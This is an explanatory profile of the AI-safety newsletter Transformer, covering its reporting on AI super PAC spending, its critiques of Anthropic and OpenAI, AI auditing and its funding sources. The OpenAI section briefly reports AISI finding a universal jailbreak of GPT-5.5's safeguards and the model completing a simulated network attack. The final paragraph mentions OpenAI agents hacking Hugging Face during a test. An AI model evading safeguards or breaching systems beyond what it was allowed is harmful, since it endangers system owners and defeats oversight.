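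Leading the Future made Bores its first target, spending $118,350 against him by mid-December and $444,352 by late January. In Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*, also in January, Hashim wrote that the attacks might help Bores stand out. He cited a betting market that gave Bores a 31% chance of winning, against 47% for Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman. A reader pointed out that people had bet less than $6,000 in that market, so the odds meant little.

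Both sides gave Transformer their own polls. Transformer reported in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* that only the pro-safety group's poll had Bores ahead. By then the two groups had spent $2.55m on the race.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Lasher, who had 39% of the vote to Bores's 35% with 85% counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future had spent about $8m against Bores, but another super PAC, backed by Michael Bloomberg, had spent $10m supporting Lasher, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. Since the gap was only four points, either group's spending might have decided the race, but it is also possible that neither did.

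Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against treating the result as a simple win for AI money. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry spent heavily to replace one supporter of regulation with another.

Other newsrooms relied on Transformer's count of the spending. In June, Fortune (2026) used it to report that pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28m on the 2026 elections and pro-industry groups $22m. These figures make it harder to describe the contest as a small safety movement facing unlimited corporate money, which is roughly how it had looked in 2025.

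Hashim went further in the 16 October issue, which he wrote with Irwin. In the lead, which he alone signed, he wrote that Leading the Future was "in dire straits". It had reported no new donations in the previous quarter and had spent $28.4m, including $8.2m against Bores, though it still had more than $20m. Most of its recent money had gone to uncompetitive races, and $200,000 had supported a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Conway reportedly regretted his donation. Brockman had withdrawn a $25m donation after OpenAI staff objected, and Hashim suggested that Transformer's reporting had helped prompt their objections.

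Safety groups were still raising money. Public First had just given another $3m to a super PAC backing Wiener, and a newer group, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4m of spending.

The lack of donations is solid evidence of trouble, but Hashim's figures don't fully explain the apparent fall in Leading the Future's cash. In June NOTUS reported that the group had spent about $24m and had $50m in cash. Its spending on races then rose by only about $4m, while its cash apparently fell by much more. Overheads or general advertising might account for the difference.

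Hashim is also too confident in his explanation. He wrote that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation and that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". Bores had lost after millions of dollars of attacks, and Hashim could not know how he would have done without them.

Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco in November, beating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Hashim had expected in January that Leading the Future would attack Wiener, but Wiener's side ended up with far more money. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18m in spending for him and $5m for Chan. His win shows that a prominent author of AI safety laws can reach Congress, but it is little evidence of whether such a candidate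 can survive heavy spending by the industry.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and outside checks

Hashim has criticised both of the leading American AI companies in signed pieces. His criticism of Anthropic is more surprising because that company is closer to Transformer's own concerns. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* (January 2026) responded to a 20,000-word essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of systems beyond human control, bioterrorism and authoritarian takeovers.

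Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. To address loss of control, he wanted to start with transparency laws such as SB 53, which would give lawmakers the evidence to write binding rules later. Hashim thought this was far too slow. SB 53, a fairly light law, passed almost three years after ChatGPT launched, so he saw no reason to expect much tougher rules within a year. He wanted Anthropic to push for them immediately. He also accused the company of watering down bills in the past, and of taking investment from undemocratic countries while warning about their power.

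Amodei's essay gives a serious answer, which is that detailed rules written too early may turn into "safety theater" and that governments find it hard to undo a bad law. California's experience also supports Amodei more than Hashim allowed. Wiener's tougher bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024, and he succeeded only with a later bill, SB 53. Part of the delay Hashim complained about therefore came from asking for more than the state would accept.

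Still, if Amodei is right about the timing, there may be no time for a second step. Hashim's case depends on whether a company like Anthropic could change what is politically possible by lobbying harder, which neither he nor Amodei could demonstrate. Amodei called for third-party audits of AI companies in September 2026. He may have come to agree with Hashim or simply reached the next stage of his own plan.

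Transformer's piece on OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, appeared in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 was new. Britain's AISI had found that the model was the most capable yet on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

OpenAI released a version to the public with safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests. AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Hashim concluded that the public could rely only on OpenAI's assurance that the model was safe, and that no AI developer should make the final decision on whether to release such a system.

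OpenAI said that outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. It also monitored users and could ban suspicious accounts, so one successful jailbreak would not necessarily lead to an attack. Hashim acknowledged most of this and did not claim that the model was dangerous. His narrower point holds, because OpenAI organised the tests it relied on and nothing obliged it to wait for AISI.

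The harder problem for Hashim is who should decide instead. A regulator that approves each model would need enough experts to test it quickly, and Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that such people are scarce. Her article, published on 13 November, examined plans for independent organisations to audit AI companies much as accountants audit their finances. Many supporters prefer these organisations to a government agency, which they expect to be slow and underfunded.

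The plans vary widely in how much work they would create. The Illinois law requires checks only on whether companies keep their own promises. A Massachusetts bill, which legislators were still negotiating, would add a separate assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to judge whether the largest developers' precautions were good enough, though Irwin thought it unlikely to pass before the new Congress. New York had dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it.

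Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "very few people" could answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable. Both work in the field and might benefit from its growth, but their concern is plausible because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies an auditor would examine.

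Recruitment may not be enough either. Krywko reported in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Representative Sara Jacobs told Transformer that she and her colleague Don Beyer were drafting a bill to have the government do some of the auditing itself until there were enough independent auditors.

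## How does Transformer approach AI risk, and do its funders influence it?

Transformer starts from the view, stated on its About page, that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, meaning tools with unprecedented capabilities that will radically reshape society. It also sees a chance of "significant societal-scale risks". Transformer considers the chances over the coming decades high enough to take seriously, though it does not claim to know the odds or the timing.

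This unsigned statement gives Transformer's position rather than Jackson's. The publication encourages its staff and contributors to publish their own views.

The statement makes only weak claims about the future. Someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at one in ten could agree with all of it. It probably has more effect on which stories Transformer runs, because Transformer promises to cover AI "through that lens", so even a small chance of catastrophe becomes a reason to choose one story over another.

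Shakeel Hashim was blunter when he opened the newsletter to the public, about a year before the relaunch. He described Transformer as "focused on AI safety" and, like his old employer the Economist, "unashamedly opinionated". He also said he firmly believed in regulating AI, which the present statement leaves out. A larger staff may need a position that everyone can accept, but Hashim's own articles have not become noticeably milder. In November 2026, *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Nvidia's chief executive should step down because he appeared to have misled the public and investors about an affair.

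### Who pays for it?

Transformer and its publisher, the Tarbell Center, get most of their money from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and also funds a good deal of research and advocacy on AI risk.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, shows that Tarbell has received about $26m since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1m of that, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1m, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave $150,000. Tarbell also pays for fellowships and grants at other outlets, and the database has no separate figure for Transformer. Still, Transformer should expect questions about Coefficient Giving's influence, as a newspaper would if its owner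 got nine-tenths of its income from one advertiser.

Transformer accepts no advertising or sponsorship, so AI companies cannot use either to buy influence. The policy also makes its grants harder to replace.

Tarbell's spending is growing. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the centre as "close to the AI safety movement" and reports that it will spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American broadcaster NPR, and that NPR will receive a separate $250,000.

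### The rules on money, sources and mistakes

According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), funders do not choose stories, review them or influence their framing. Transformer promises to disclose the connection when it reports on a funder or interviews a funder's employee. It claims the same independence from the Tarbell Center. Hashim can keep other Tarbell managers out of a story, but the separation is incomplete because he edits Transformer and sits on Tarbell's leadership team.

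Staff may not own shares in individual companies that Transformer covers, and a reporter married to an AI company's employee could not cover that company. Freelance writers need only tell their editor about a conflict of interest, and the editor decides whether readers should know. Jackson edits freelance work, so presumably makes some of those decisions.

Transformer's disclosure rules have two gaps. Reporters do not have to disclose friendships, which could matter in a field as small as AI safety. The larger gap is that the rules cover people who work for a funder but not people whose employer shares a funder with Transformer, and Coefficient Giving supports many organisations that work on AI risk.

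Transformer treats conversations with sources as on the record unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand. Sources cannot approve on-the-record quotes or read drafts, though reporters may check facts with them. Transformer grants anonymity where it sees good reason, such as fear of an employer's retaliation, and never describes a press officer as "a source familiar". It also promises to put criticisms to their target before publication. It is unclear whether Hashim did this for his article on Huang, where he quoted the Nvidia board's public statement of confidence but mentioned no request for comment.

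Transformer lets its journalists use AI tools for research, drafting and editing, and promises to check the results as it would any other copy. It marks corrections openly and also prints corrections of serious newsletter errors in a later issue.

Transformer followed two of these rules in the September 2025 issue that carried Jackson's item on British ministers. Hashim wrote the lead item, about a bill from Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. He quoted Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, who thought the bill would make any AI regulation from Congress "irrelevant". Hashim called this perhaps overstated but "directionally correct", and Transformer disclosed in the next sentence that the institute funds its publisher. He also agreed with Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, who was on the other side of the debate, that waivers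 could help companies escape archaic rules.

Further down, an unsigned note corrected Transformer's report from a week earlier that California's SB 53 had passed the state Assembly. The bill had not yet passed there.

The correction was prompt and clear, and the disclosure was useful because it let readers discount Hashim's qualified support for Kleinman if they wished. But the institute has supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded funding, and readers had to look elsewhere on the site to learn about the rest.

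### What the critics object to

OpenAI has complained about Tarbell's funding, though to NBC News rather than to Transformer. In autumn 2025 NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The reporter was on a Tarbell fellowship, and one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had privately objected to the reporter's funding. NBC then added a disclosure.

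Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that there was a "strict firewall" between funders and fellows, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said the funder was not involved in coverage decisions. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

OpenAI was right that readers deserved to know that a group in the story had helped pay for it, and NBC evidently agreed. According to Tani, though, OpenAI's frustration was not with the reporting itself.

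Tani thought Tarbell's fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. But he advised editors to consider carefully before using reporters paid by an outside body with an ideological point of view, especially when trust in the media was so low. His employer, Semafor, had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

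One defence of such funding is that newsrooms cannot afford enough specialist reporters. In *38.4*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2025) discussed this shortage of resources with Hashim and treated Tarbell as one effort to improve AI journalism.

#### Choosing the subjects

In *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 Tarbell fellows' published work. Their most frequent subjects included AI safety and regulation, deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and data centres' energy use. The Examiner connected this coverage with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. Tarbell's main funders all have ties to the movement.

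The pattern is real, but the Examiner's explanation for it is weak. Many people outside effective altruism worry about deepfakes and electricity bills. The Examiner also acknowledged that negative headlines attract more readers, which would push any reporter toward negative coverage. It did not compare the reporters Tarbell funds with other AI reporters, so there is no way to tell how much difference the money made.

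*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a June 2026 post in the hostile newsletter Dossier, makes the better argument that an organisation deciding which pitches are worth thousands of dollars exercises editorial power before anyone starts writing, however little it interferes afterwards. Much of the post is name-calling, and it gives no example of a funder changing a story, but the argument does not depend on one.

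The concern about funder influence takes a slightly different form at Transformer. Coefficient Giving funds the whole publication rather than individual stories, and the editor, Hashim, had already announced his views, advised AI safety organisations on communications, and run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A funder does not need to pressure an editor who already agrees with it. In his first public post, Hashim acknowledged that "the potential for bias is there".

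The firewall therefore protects only against direct interference, such as a donor blocking a story. None of these critics gives an example of that happening at Transformer. The money probably influences which publications exist more than it influences the content of any single article.

#### Networks and wording

Sources and donors also overlap. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI testing group Apollo Research, directed $10,000 to Tarbell through Manifund. Several Tarbell journalists had interviewed him, and he found that they were better prepared than many of their senior colleagues and often asked critical questions.

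Hashim called the congressional candidates Scott Wiener and Alex Bores "AI safety champions" in his signed lead for the 24 October 2025 issue of Transformer. The phrase proves little by itself, because "champion" can just mean an advocate.

The end of the same item is a better example. Hashim told readers that many AI safety advocates were "rather wealthy" and that many people were promising each candidate the $7,000 maximum. He was right to include this. But although both sides had rich donors, he called the candidates' backing "valuable grassroots support" and described the industry's money as something that might crush them.

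None of this published criticism concerns Jackson personally. Semafor, the Examiner and Dossier wrote about Tarbell's fellows and grants rather than Transformer's staff. Nathan Leamer of the industry group Build American AI attacked Transformer's funders directly in January 2026, but he was answering Hashim's questions about Build American AI's own funding.

### Articles that go the other way

Nobody has published a count of how Transformer's articles lean, so the evidence has to come from individual pieces. One example is Hashim's criticism of Anthropic, which Tani describes as having ties to Coefficient Giving's predecessor. Transformer's relaunch also included an article by James Ball on the "often misguided" debate about AI's environmental impact, one of the worries that the Examiner found among Tarbell's fellows.

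Jackson edited Duncan Weldon's November 2025 article for Transformer, *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*. Weldon compared today's opponents of AI with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The textile industry employed as many as a million people, but active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands. They were mostly skilled workers with a lot to lose, and far more people gained from cheaper cloth. Weldon expected the same to happen with AI. He gave the example of cheaper legal advice, which would annoy junior lawyers but please nearly everyone else.

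Weldon had doubts about the comparison because AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have much more political influence than textile workers did, and because the gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones might be longer this time or "maybe unbridgeable". One commenter went further, arguing that history is a poor guide because earlier machines extended human thought while AI replaces it.

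The article is unwelcome to anyone who hopes that public anger will slow AI down. It conflicts less with Transformer's basic outlook, because Weldon assumed that AI might transform the economy and suggested that the more labour it saves, the more resistance it will meet. Jackson's editing therefore shows that he was willing to publish an unwelcome prediction, but not that he broke with the publication's premise.

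Chris Stokel-Walker's October 2025 article for Transformer, *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, is a harder test because it questioned how serious one of AI's dangers is. Jackson oversaw it as managing editor and shared it on Bluesky, but is not known to have edited it. Stokel-Walker asked experts whether AI could soon cause a catastrophic cyberattack, such as an attack on a power grid or a nuclear plant. John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI pointed out that even NotPetya, potentially the costliest attack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, which was serious but not world-changing. The security technologist Bruce Schneier was not worried either. He said AI was still poor at breaking into a network when simply told to, and he expected it to help defenders more in the long run because they could find and fix flaws first.

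Stokel-Walker also included a warning from Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, that nobody had the data to measure such an unfamiliar risk and that people might feel safer than they were. A publication that only wanted to alarm its readers would have had little reason to run such a balanced article.

Schneier's low opinion of AI's hacking skills soon became outdated, though he had predicted that they would improve. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and in July OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. Halstead's point about scale has lasted better, because neither case came close to the kind of disaster he was discussing.
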